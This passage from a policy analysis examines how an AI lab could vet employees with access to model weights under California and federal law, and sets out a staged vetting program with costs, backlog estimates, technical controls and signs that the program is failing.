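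2. It tells the applicant in writing that it will order a report and gets written permission. In *Gilberg v. California Check Cashing Stores* (2019), a federal appeals court held that the federal notice can't share a document with state ones, so the lab needs separate forms.
3. The screening company reports convictions from roughly the past seven years. ICRAA generally bars it from reporting older ones.
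4. If a conviction worries the lab, it has to consider how serious the offense was, how long ago it happened and how it relates to the job.
5. Before refusing the applicant, the lab sends a preliminary notice with a copy of the report and allows at least five business days for a reply.
6. The lab considers the reply, and if it still refuses, it sends a final notice.

A broker-dealer or a nuclear plant would see in the FBI's record that the woman in the earlier example was convicted nine years ago of stealing tools from a warehouse, but a screening company couldn't report the conviction to an AI lab. If a San Francisco lab found the conviction on its own, a city ordinance would stop it from counting a conviction that old against her for most jobs.

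Commercial searches have also become harder in California. In a 2021 case about Riverside County, a state appeals court ruled that courts may not let the public search their electronic indexes by date of birth or driver's license number. Screening companies now have more trouble telling apart people with the same name.

### Credit reports

Since 2012, section 1024.5 of California's Labor Code has barred most employers from using credit reports to make decisions about staff. One exception covers jobs with access to trade secrets, provided that the employer makes reasonable efforts to keep them secret. Model weights and unpublished research methods should qualify, so the hypothetical lab could run credit checks on the 600 people with sensitive access but not on most of the other 2,400. It could probably check managers among the 2,400, because the law separately allows checks for managerial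 jobs. The law also allows checks for jobs with regular access to all three of a person's bank or credit card details, Social Security number and date of birth, which probably covers payroll staff.

If a lab left its research documents open to everyone on the company's chat system, an applicant could argue that the lab hadn't met the condition of making reasonable efforts to keep them secret, and so had no right to the credit report.

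The lab must tell the applicant which exception it is relying on and follow the FCRA's rules on permission and copies. These conditions are manageable, but there is a better reason to limit credit checks: a credit report is little help in predicting who will become a spy.

### Psychological, lie detector and drug tests

The Americans with Disabilities Act treats a test that can reveal a mental disorder as a medical examination. In *Karraker v. Rent-A-Center* (2005), a federal appeals court ruled that the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory was such an examination, even though the employer used it to choose managers, not to diagnose anyone. A lab can therefore give such a test only after a conditional offer, and only if it tests everyone entering the same category of job. For example, it could test all new storage administrators, but it couldn't single out one who seemed nervous in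 the interview.

If the lab then rejects someone because of a disability, it has to show that its reason was job-related and necessary for the business. This would be difficult, because nobody has shown that these tests predict who will steal secrets. Testing current employees is even harder, because the lab has to meet that standard just to give the test. An employee who applies for a more sensitive job counts as an applicant for it, so the lab could test people as they enter the critical tier.

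California's constitution protects privacy against private companies as well as the government. In *Soroka v. Dayton Hudson Corporation* (1991), a state appeals court sided with applicants for security guard jobs at Target who had to answer test questions about their religious beliefs and sexual orientation. The case settled before the state's highest court could rule, so it isn't a binding precedent, but it shows the legal risk of buying a test without reviewing its questions.

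Intelligence agencies also use polygraphs, but the Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from giving lie detector tests to applicants. The act makes no exception for a lab that wants to test applicants to protect its secrets.

A California employer can usually give every applicant a drug test after a job offer, but random tests of employees are harder to justify. The railroad Southern Pacific fired a computer programmer for refusing one, and a jury awarded her about $485,000. In *Luck v. Southern Pacific Transportation Company* (1990), an appeals court upheld the award, partly because her job had no direct connection to the safe running of trains. Most AI lab staff could make a similar argument. Since 2024, state law has also barred most employers from penalizing people for using cannabis away from work, or for failing a test that detects only the traces cannabis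 leaves after its effects wear off.

### Nationality and foreign contacts

A lab may ask all applicants whether they can lawfully work in the United States, and it may ask about citizenship when it has to comply with export rules. The law mainly restricts what the lab does with the answers.

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act bans discrimination based on national origin. The Immigration and Nationality Act also bans most employers from hiring or firing in ways that favor citizens over refugees, people granted asylum and many permanent residents. People on temporary work visas don't have this second protection, but Title VII still covers them.

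| Policy at a lab | Likely legal result |
|---|---|
| Only US citizens may apply for critical jobs | Unlawful, unless a law, regulation or government contract requires it |
| Nobody born in China may reach the weights | Unlawful |
| A Chinese citizen on a work visa must wait for an export license before seeing controlled technology | Lawful, because export rules require it |
| Everyone in a critical job answers the same questions about foreign pay and government ties | Generally lawful |

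Export rules are the main legal reason to treat staff differently by citizenship. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* explains that showing controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. Permanent residents don't count as foreign persons under these rules. Companies in other industries use technology control plans, written procedures for who may see what and how the company screens those people.

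Employers can face federal claims over how they combine export checks with checks on permission to work. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 to settle such claims. The Justice Department said the company had made permanent residents show a foreign passport, which the law didn't require.

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department required a license before any foreign person could use two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), from Senator Schiff's office, confirms that this included foreign employees inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it suspended access worldwide. It also cut off its foreign staff. The department lifted the controls on June 30. For those 18 days, Anthropic had a legal duty to deny unlicensed foreign employees access to the models, which would normally expose it to a discrimination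 claim.

A permanent rule of this kind would be very damaging. Just Security cites an estimate that about 70 percent of leading US-based AI researchers in 2023 were born or educated abroad.

Asking about conduct is legally safer than asking about birthplace. Just Security cites an arms export rule that focuses on "substantive contacts" with certain countries, such as regular travel, business ties or continuing contact with a government's agents. These questions can still disadvantage immigrants, who are more likely to visit relatives abroad, so a lab should be able to explain why each question matters to the job. State law also bars a lab from requiring applicants to give it access to their private social media accounts.

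### The dispute over ICRAA

California's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act (ICRAA) applies when an outside company reports on someone's character, reputation, personal characteristics or way of life. The employer must disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry, get written permission and supply a copy of the report if the person asks for one. A person who sues successfully can recover actual damages or $10,000, whichever is greater, but the $10,000 minimum doesn't apply in class actions.

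Lyons told the Senate Judiciary Committee in April 2026 that this law in effect prevents companies from checking staff for foreign influence, because an applicant shouldn't see a counterintelligence assessment. He has a point. Suppose an investigator finds an applicant's name on the program of a conference run by a foreign military university. If the applicant is working for that government, he learns from the report which traces to remove, and his handlers can prepare the next candidate better.

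California had good reasons for the duties, though, since people can't correct a report they never see. The legislature passed ICRAA in 1975 to make screening companies fair, accurate and respectful of privacy. It later cited identity theft too, because victims may not learn that someone has used their name until an employer or landlord turns them down.

Mistakes are especially likely when a screening company looks into an applicant's foreign ties. Many Chinese researchers have the same name in the Latin alphabet, so the company could easily attribute one person's military funding to another. If it made this mistake with 1 percent of 1,000 applicants, ten people could lose a job offer without learning why.

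Lyons also overstates how much ICRAA prevents. The law mainly regulates reports from outside companies, so a lab's own investigators can research an applicant's foreign ties without handing over their analysis. They must still supply copies of certain public records they collect, such as court judgments. The California Consumer Privacy Act also lets applicants ask a large company for personal information it holds, with exceptions. ICRAA's notice and copy duties don't apply when an employer orders a report because it suspects someone of misconduct, such as copying files, but this exception doesn't cover routine checks on new applicants.

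The restriction most affects small labs that have no investigators. Anthropic and OpenAI have hired dozens of specialists and could do much of the work themselves.

Just Security describes two remedies. The federal government could do the research, keep the sensitive findings to itself and give the lab only a recommendation about access. Or Congress could override specific procedures in ICRAA and similar state laws for a defined set of sensitive AI jobs, leaving those protections in place for everyone else. Lyons wants Congress to go further by overriding the statute to let technology companies check employees for foreign ties, and by making counterintelligence assessments mandatory for every federal contractor and grant recipient.

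Leaving the findings with the government would protect sources best, but it would be hard on an innocent applicant. The lab would know only that an agency had advised against access, so its reviewing official couldn't judge the evidence or explain the decision. The applicant would need a way to challenge the finding inside the government, as people who are denied a security clearance usually do.

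Overriding ICRAA alone wouldn't solve the problem Lyons describes, because the FCRA also requires an employer to give an applicant a copy of a purchased report before rejecting them over it. Congress would have to change the FCRA too, and it could base a compromise on the law's existing rule for misconduct investigations. When an employer hires an outside investigator to look into suspected misconduct and acts on the findings, it can give the employee a summary that leaves out the sources. Under a similar rule for sensitive AI jobs, a lab would tell applicants roughly what it believed about them without revealing how it found out.

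### What the government has asked and offered

On April 29, 2026, Senators Chuck Grassley and Jim Banks wrote to the heads of nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026) reproduces the letter and gives a May 26 deadline for replies. The senators asked how each company vets and monitors people with privileged access, how many people can access the model weights, how many of those are Chinese nationals, and which jobs, if any, are closed to Chinese nationals.

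A company that answers the last question by saying some jobs are closed may be admitting to unlawful discrimination, unless an export rule or contract requires the restriction, but it may look careless to the senators if it says none are. The letter also asked what government help would be useful, and a company could reasonably have replied that it needed clearer law on this point.

In June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) told the Pentagon, the Energy Department and intelligence officials to form partnerships with willing companies within 120 days, by early October. The partnerships "may include" help with personnel vetting, so agencies could meet the deadline without offering that help. As of early December, they don't appear to have announced a vetting program.

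The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives from six companies signed on September 29, doesn't seem to address staff vetting. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: internal controls on models, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. An auditor could choose to check who has access to the weights, but the accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements.

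Congress has paid more attention to insiders, mostly at companies that sell to the Pentagon. Two provisions are already law. Apollo Research's *AI Security in the NDAA* (2025) reports that section 1513 of the 2026 defense act requires a Pentagon security framework that covers insider threats. According to Lawfare, section 6601 directs the National Security Agency to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft by foreign states.

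*Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes the newest proposal, from Banks and Senator Kirsten Gillibrand. Companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more would have to report who has access to their model weights. They would also have to certify at least every 90 days that their information was still accurate, and report any theft of weights within 72 hours of discovering it.

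Two proposals from June take other approaches. The House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), offered by Representative Ronny Jackson, comes closest to a vetting standard. It would have the Pentagon publish guidance on vetting and monitoring staff at its AI contractors, but the guidance would be explicitly voluntary. Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* lists a foreign adversary's use of compromised staff as a security incident.

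| Measure | Status | What it does about staff |
|---|---|---|
| Defense act, section 1513 | Law | Requires a security framework that covers insider threats |
| Defense act, section 6601 | Law | Requires guidance against theft by foreign states |
| Jackson amendment | Offered in June 2026 | Voluntary guidance on vetting |
| Gillibrand bill | Introduced in June 2026 | Counts compromised staff as a kind of security incident |
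| Banks–Gillibrand bill | Proposed by October 2026 | Makes large contractors report who can reach the weights |

Requiring labs to report who can access the weights would be useful because they would have to keep an accurate list. But none of these measures appears to give labs access to FBI records or change what labs may ask applicants.

### What only a statute could supply

A lab can improve its interviews, technical controls and in-house research without Congress, but it can't give itself the right to send fingerprints to the FBI or to receive alerts when an employee is arrested. Congress could grant that right, as it did for banks and nuclear plants. A California licensing law would give only state officials access to the criminal records.

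A statute requiring labs to run checks would also remove several other obstacles, because many of California's limits exempt employers that are legally required to check. The Fair Chance Act exempts jobs for which the law requires a criminal background check. ICRAA lifts its seven-year limit when a government regulator explicitly requires an employer to look for older records. The state's credit rule exempts information that the law requires an employer to obtain. This is partly why Diablo Canyon, California's last working nuclear plant, can investigate an electrician more thoroughly than a San Francisco lab can investigate someone with access to its model weights.

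Only legislation could excuse a lab from giving applicants a copy of a purchased report. Congress would have to amend the FCRA, and either Congress or California's legislature could change ICRAA. The president can tell agencies to help with vetting, but can't override either law by memorandum.

Labs would also need legislation to protect them when they share dismissal records, because state law gives only limited protection to truthful references. Only a statute could make every lab meet the same standard, let a regulator inspect the labs' files, and guarantee a hearing to people the labs turn away.

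## A vetting program for an AI lab, step by step

The hypothetical lab with 3,000 staff can set up most of a vetting program without new legislation from Congress. It would borrow much from nuclear plants and brokerages, but it has to change nearly every step because it has fewer legal powers than they do and is more concerned about theft than sabotage.

### Sorting jobs and asking for consent

The lab first sorts its staff into tiers: 540 people in sensitive jobs, 60 in critical jobs, and 2,400 whom the program does not cover. It uses the securities rule's default coverage for the sensitive tier and the nuclear plants' monthly list for the critical tier. However, it counts permission to read a secret as access.

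*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed plan of this kind, which has five tiers. It is a draft written for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that works with security engineers from the labs. SL5 is the highest of five security levels defined at the research organization RAND, and it means protection against the most capable foreign governments. Under the draft, a lab assigns every position to a tier and reviews the assignment each year and whenever the duties change significantly. Five tiers fit the burden to the job more closely than three, but each extra boundary is another one for managers to dispute. Three should be enough for this lab, though the yearly review is worth copying.

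The lab next makes a conditional job offer, provides the legal notices and, as nuclear plants do, gets the applicant's signed consent. It should not adopt the nuclear practice of showing other employers that an applicant withdrew. Someone who withdraws may have taken another job, and no regulator requires the lab to tell its rivals. The notice should state who will read the applicant's file and when the lab will destroy it.

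### Checking identity and history

Because the lab lacks the FBI search that nuclear plants rely on, it puts more effort into meeting the person. A security officer examines the person's identity documents face to face and takes the precautions described earlier against impostors.

The lab questions past employers, as the nuclear industry does, but goes back seven years instead of three, the period in the NRC's guidance for its lighter program. It asks why the person left as well as when. It also buys a criminal search, which costs little, but orders credit reports only for critical jobs, where they may prompt a useful conversation.

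The lab leaves out the psychological test, which would add about $420 a person at the NRC's 2009 prices, and instead asks about outside work, foreign funding and ties to foreign governments.

Thiergart and colleagues would have everyone fill in a "Private SF-86", modeled on the long questionnaire for security clearances but limited to what a private employer can lawfully find out. In their two highest tiers, investigators would also interview the applicant and the references. The interviews make sense for the 60 critical jobs. The full questionnaire is harder to justify for 540 researchers and assistants, because the files would be a target for theft. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had stolen the background investigation records of about 21.5 million people. The lab should ask only for what it will use, and store the answers away from the research network.

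### Deciding, and hearing appeals

One reviewing official reads the whole file and decides, as at a nuclear plant. This person should report to the general counsel or a board committee rather than to the head of research, who wants the post filled. The official should write down reasons for approvals as well as refusals so that an auditor can judge the approvals later. Clearing someone with a serious conviction, or a dismissal for taking files, should need a second signature.

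The draft SL5 standard would let people start work during vetting if other controls make up for the missing checks. For a sensitive job, that could mean working only with published models until the last former employer replies, but nobody should start a critical job before vetting is finished.

A refused person is told the reasons and can appeal to someone outside the company, whereas at a nuclear plant the company's own managers hear the appeal. The lab could appoint a retired judge with security experience for a fixed term and a fixed fee. If the official refuses 2 percent of about 250 cases a year, five people could appeal, and the lab can afford to give each of them a proper hearing.

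### Observation, rechecks and departures

Like the nuclear industry, the lab requires staff to report colleagues' worrying conduct to one official, but it replaces the industry's broad list of signs with a few specific acts. It skips drug tests and relies more on logs, including records of what staff type into internal models and what comes back. A nuclear plant doesn't need these records, but Just Security recommends them for labs because a model can generate sensitive information that was never in a file. The records will also contain half-formed ideas and complaints about the boss, so investigators should need a named case before they read them.

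The lab rechecks staff at the intervals used in nuclear power, asks them every year about outside work, and runs a new check when someone moves into a more sensitive job.

When people leave, the lab closes their accounts the same day, collects their devices and checks what they copied in their last few weeks. It records why they left, as a securities firm does on Form U5. But the lab keeps the record itself and answers when a new employer asks, which is safer under California law. Thiergart and colleagues would also restrict former custodians of the weights. In California, these restrictions could cover secrets but generally not where the person works next, because the state voids most noncompete agreements.

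### The yearly load

With 600 covered staff and 20 percent turnover, the lab has 120 new cases a year. Rechecking 540 people every five years adds 108 cases a year, and rechecking the other 60 every three years adds 20, for a total of 248. The six hours for a new case is the NRC's 2009 estimate for a background check, and the other times are assumptions.

| Work | Cases a year | Hours each | Hours a year |
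|---|---|---|---|
| New staff | 120 | 6 | 720 |
| Five-year rechecks | 108 | 3 | 324 |
| Three-year rechecks | 20 | 3 | 60 |
| Yearly questions about outside work | 600 | 0.5 | 300 |
| Following up flags | 24 | 5 | 120 |
| Departures | 120 | 1 | 120 |
| Total | | | 1,644 |

At the NRC's rate of $150 an hour, this costs about $250,000 in 2009 prices, or perhaps $380,000 today. But the lab has to hire staff rather than pay for individual hours. AI labs typically pay counterintelligence staff $200,000 to $500,000 each, so two screeners and a reviewing official would cost between $600,000 and $1.5 million a year. This works out to $1,000 to $2,500 a year for each covered employee, which is small compared with the value of the weights.

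The count of 128 rechecks a year is probably too high, because it assumes that people stay long enough to be due for one. If one in five leaves each year, regardless of how long they have been there, only about 65 people a year will reach a recheck. That makes the program cheaper, but it also shows a weakness in the nuclear intervals, because about two-thirds of people in sensitive jobs would leave before their first five-year recheck. For most of them, the yearly questions would be the only repeated check.

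Thiergart and colleagues propose much shorter intervals, from 18 months in the lowest tier to 13 months in the highest. If the lab rechecked its sensitive tier every 18 months and its critical tier every 13, it would do about 415 rechecks a year. A sensible compromise would be to start with the nuclear intervals and shorten them if the rechecks find problems that the yearly questions missed.

### Clearing the backlog

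The first year is harder because 600 people already have access and nobody has vetted them to this standard. Vetting them takes 3,600 hours, at six hours each. Ten new people also arrive each month, which adds 60 hours a month. The table is based on each screener spending 120 hours a month on files, and it doesn't account for existing staff who leave before they are vetted.

| Screeners | Hours a month left for existing staff | Critical tier done | Everyone done |
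|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180 | 2 months | 20 months |
| 4 | 420 | Under 1 month | About 9 months |
| 6 | 660 | About half a month | 5 to 6 months |

Two screeners can handle a normal year's vetting but would take most of two years to clear the backlog of existing staff. The lab could borrow two more screeners for nine months and begin with the 60 people in critical jobs, since any of them could already copy the weights. It should vet new hires next, so that recruitment doesn't stop, and then the other 540 staff.

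Clearing everyone in one burst would make their rechecks come due together. Five years later, about 180 of the 540 would still be at the lab, all due for a recheck within the same nine months. Rechecking some of them early would spread the work.

Existing staff also need different treatment from applicants. They took their jobs without agreeing to be vetted, and some have years of good conduct, which gives the official better evidence than a call to an old employer could. An employee who won't consent could move to a job outside the sensitive tier, at the same pay if possible.

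### What the lab can't do alone

| Who has to act | What they can add |
|---|---|
| The lab | Tiers, identity checks, interviews, yearly questions, outside appeals |
| Other labs | A common standard, so that each can rely on the others' checks, and frank answers about former staff |
| Federal agencies | Warnings about foreign recruiters, and help with vetting |
| Congress or a regulator | FBI records, arrest alerts, a minimum for every lab, inspections |

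The June 2026 presidential memorandum already permits agencies to help. But in July, Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) reported that the White House had not set up a dedicated counterintelligence framework for AI, as it had for quantum technology. In *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, Feith proposed to the House Intelligence Committee that the government give labs classified warnings and support with investigations and vetting, and that labs in return meet serious standards for privileged access and monitoring. A lab that learned the name of a front company could check it against its staff's answers to the yearly questions about outside work, which would make those questions far more useful.

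### Five ways to set a common standard

A nuclear-style federal rule would bind every lab, so a lab that vetted carefully wouldn't lose recruits to a rival that asked fewer questions. It could also give labs access to the FBI's records. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a gradual route, in which companies first have to tell the government how they protect their model weights, and the requirements become stricter as models improve. But the nuclear checks would rarely find a state-recruited insider. Congress could write the wrong checks into law, and inspectors would then spend years confirming that labs had done them.

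**An industry body like FINRA** could hire specialists and update its standards faster than a federal agency, and labs might show it files that they wouldn't show the government. But FINRA oversees thousands of firms and answers to the SEC. An AI body might depend on half a dozen companies for nearly all its money, and any of them could threaten to leave. It would need compulsory membership and a regulator above it, so creating it would still require an act of Congress.

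**Export-control plans.** AI labs could adopt technology control plans now, as companies in other industries have. Just Security's version grades the vetting by access:

- most foreign employees get a check of their immigration status and a search of government watchlists
- people who query unreleased models, or test them for help with weapons or hacking, answer questions about their foreign contacts
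- the few who could move weights or switch off a model's safeguards face the closest scrutiny

The best argument for the plans is that they would let most foreign researchers keep working. But export rules apply only to foreign persons, and most of the spies in Herbig's most recent group were born in the United States. Chinese citizens may still need a license for controlled work, with a separate application for each person.

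**Government clearances for a few posts.** Federal investigators can search intelligence files that employers cannot see, and lying to them can be a crime. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) suggests either extending clearances to researchers in sensitive jobs or using parts of the process, such as the search for foreign intelligence ties, without granting a clearance. The second option is more practical. According to RAND, a clearance requires sponsorship by a federal agency and duties that call for classified information. Most lab staff have neither. Clearances also generally go only to US citizens.

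Delay is another risk. According to ClearanceJobs' *State of the Security Clearance Process* (2025), the Defense Department had a backlog of more than 500,000 investigations before Congress reformed the process in 2004. Sixty lab employees wouldn't strain the system, but they might have to wait behind other applicants. The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked adapted government checks tenth among security measures for cost-effectiveness and outside the top ten for importance.

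**Technical limits.** The technical limits in the draft SL5 standard rely less on trust than the other four steps do. The draft would keep the weights in "Weight Enclaves", isolated systems that run only approved, signed code, on a network with no outside connection. Two people would have to be present in the most sensitive areas. Even if every other defense failed, a physical limit on the outgoing connection would slow anyone copying the weights, whatever their motives or record. The draft doesn't yet give a figure, but if the weights fill two terabytes and the connection carries 100 kilobytes a second, copying them would take about 230 days.

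DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026) report in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* that researchers similarly called for tighter controls on what employees can access in response to the hidden recorder. But these limits would slow honest work, and they can't stop a researcher from remembering an idea. Thiergart and colleagues concede that the cap might rule out training one model across several distant data centers.

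Someone also has to run the controls. IANA's *KSK Personnel Security Policy* covers the staff who manage a master key for authenticating internet addresses, a job that requires several people to act together. It warns that neglecting personnel security "will jeopardize multi-person control", because two corrupt people can satisfy a two-person rule. Technical limits therefore reduce the importance of vetting the 540 but increase it for whoever remains among the 60.

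The timetable is also in doubt. The SL5 Task Force wants labs to be able to reach its standard by 2028 or 2029, and MATS, a research training program, says the task force is building mock data centers in coordination with labs. Gekker and colleagues expect SL5 to take at least five years and to need the government's help. They think labs could reach SL3 in about one year and SL4 in two or three. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national program to speed up the work, including on personnel security.

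A lab can combine these approaches without a new law. It could adopt Just Security's grading for all staff, whatever their citizenship, and build the cheaper technical limits first.

### Lost recruits and suspicion of foreign-born staff

Some good people will refuse to be vetted, and others will take a rival's offer while they wait. Gekker and colleagues, who favor stronger vetting, accept that too much of it can slow research and put off talented people. If one in 20 refused, the lab would lose about six recruits a year. Losing one exceptional researcher could hurt the lab more than paying for the whole program.

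The lab can lose fewer candidates to vetting by promising a decision within a set time and letting people start on less sensitive work while they wait. It should also ask everyone who turns down an offer why. If many of them mention vetting, the lab may have put too many jobs in the sensitive tier.

The risk is greatest with researchers from abroad. Just Security cites a survey in which 38 percent of researchers who published at leading AI conferences had been undergraduates in China. China is trying to recruit many of the same people. Just Security also cites a report that administration officials had considered barring foreign employees from the most advanced models. A researcher who has read that may see a questionnaire about foreign contacts as the first step toward being forced out.

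Asking everyone the same questions helps, but foreign staff will still have less complete files and longer waits when institutions abroad don't answer. Thiergart and colleagues list screening non-US citizens among their unsolved problems. When a foreign record is missing, the lab should tell its reviewing official to interview the person instead and not to count the missing record against them.

It should also check for bias, which is difficult with so few refusals. Suppose half the cases involve foreign-born people, and four of the year's five refusals are among them. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven, in either direction, more than a third of the time. Delays and extra interviews are much more common than refusals, so an outside analyst would learn more by comparing how often each group faces them.

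### False security and the missing inspector

Vetting can make a lab careless if managers treat cleared staff as safe. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) acknowledges that even excellent personnel security can't remove the risk from foreign agents. The same paper counts a low number of flagged people as evidence of safety when the vetting is thorough. That evidence is weak on its own, since a screener who misses problems also flags few people. The lab should report the number alongside its screeners' results on invented files with planted problems. It should also make it a rule that passing a check never gives anyone wider access than their job needs.

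The hardest objection to answer is that a lab has no inspector. A nuclear plant that skips a check risks enforcement action by the NRC, while a lab that skips one breaks only its own policy. The September 2026 White House accord doesn't fill this gap. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the accord's message to the companies as "police yourselves". If the lab asked, the accord's outside auditor could examine vetting files and run the planted-file test. The lab could also publish how many people it vetted, refused and exempted, and how many rechecks were late.

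But the lab would still choose the auditor, pay for the audit and decide what to publish. Gekker and colleagues suggest that a joint board of government and industry could oversee audits, which would make them more independent. (Three of them disclose that they work for Irregular, which sells security audits to AI labs.) Until a board like that exists, a lab under pressure to release a model can stop doing the checks, and outsiders may never find out.

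### Signs that the program is failing

A year without refusals should worry the board. If 2 percent of the 248 cases deserved a refusal, the chance of seeing none would be less than 1 percent. Nobody knows the right rate, and some unsuitable people will withdraw first, so the board should read a sample of approvals before it draws a conclusion. Several other signs are easy to measure:

- Exemptions grow faster than the staff, or nobody ever cancels one.
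- The critical list creeps up from 60 to 100 without any new systems to run.
- Rechecks are late and the people concerned keep their access.
- Temporary access lasts for months.
- Senior hires get through in two days while everyone else takes three weeks.
- Screeners miss more of the planted problems than they did the year before.
- The outside reviewer never overturns a refusal, or overturns most of them.
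- Coworkers report nobody, or mostly report people who have criticized the company.

One of these alone may have an innocent explanation, such as rechecks running late because a screener is ill. But late rechecks together with growing exemptions suggest managers have started to treat the program as an obstacle.

Unanswered warnings from staff are another bad sign. According to AsiaOne, some OpenAI employees had raised concerns about the company's security before it launched ChatGPT in late 2022, and several former employees weren't surprised when it found the recorder. A lab could keep a dated list of such warnings and have a board committee ask every three months what the lab has done about each one.
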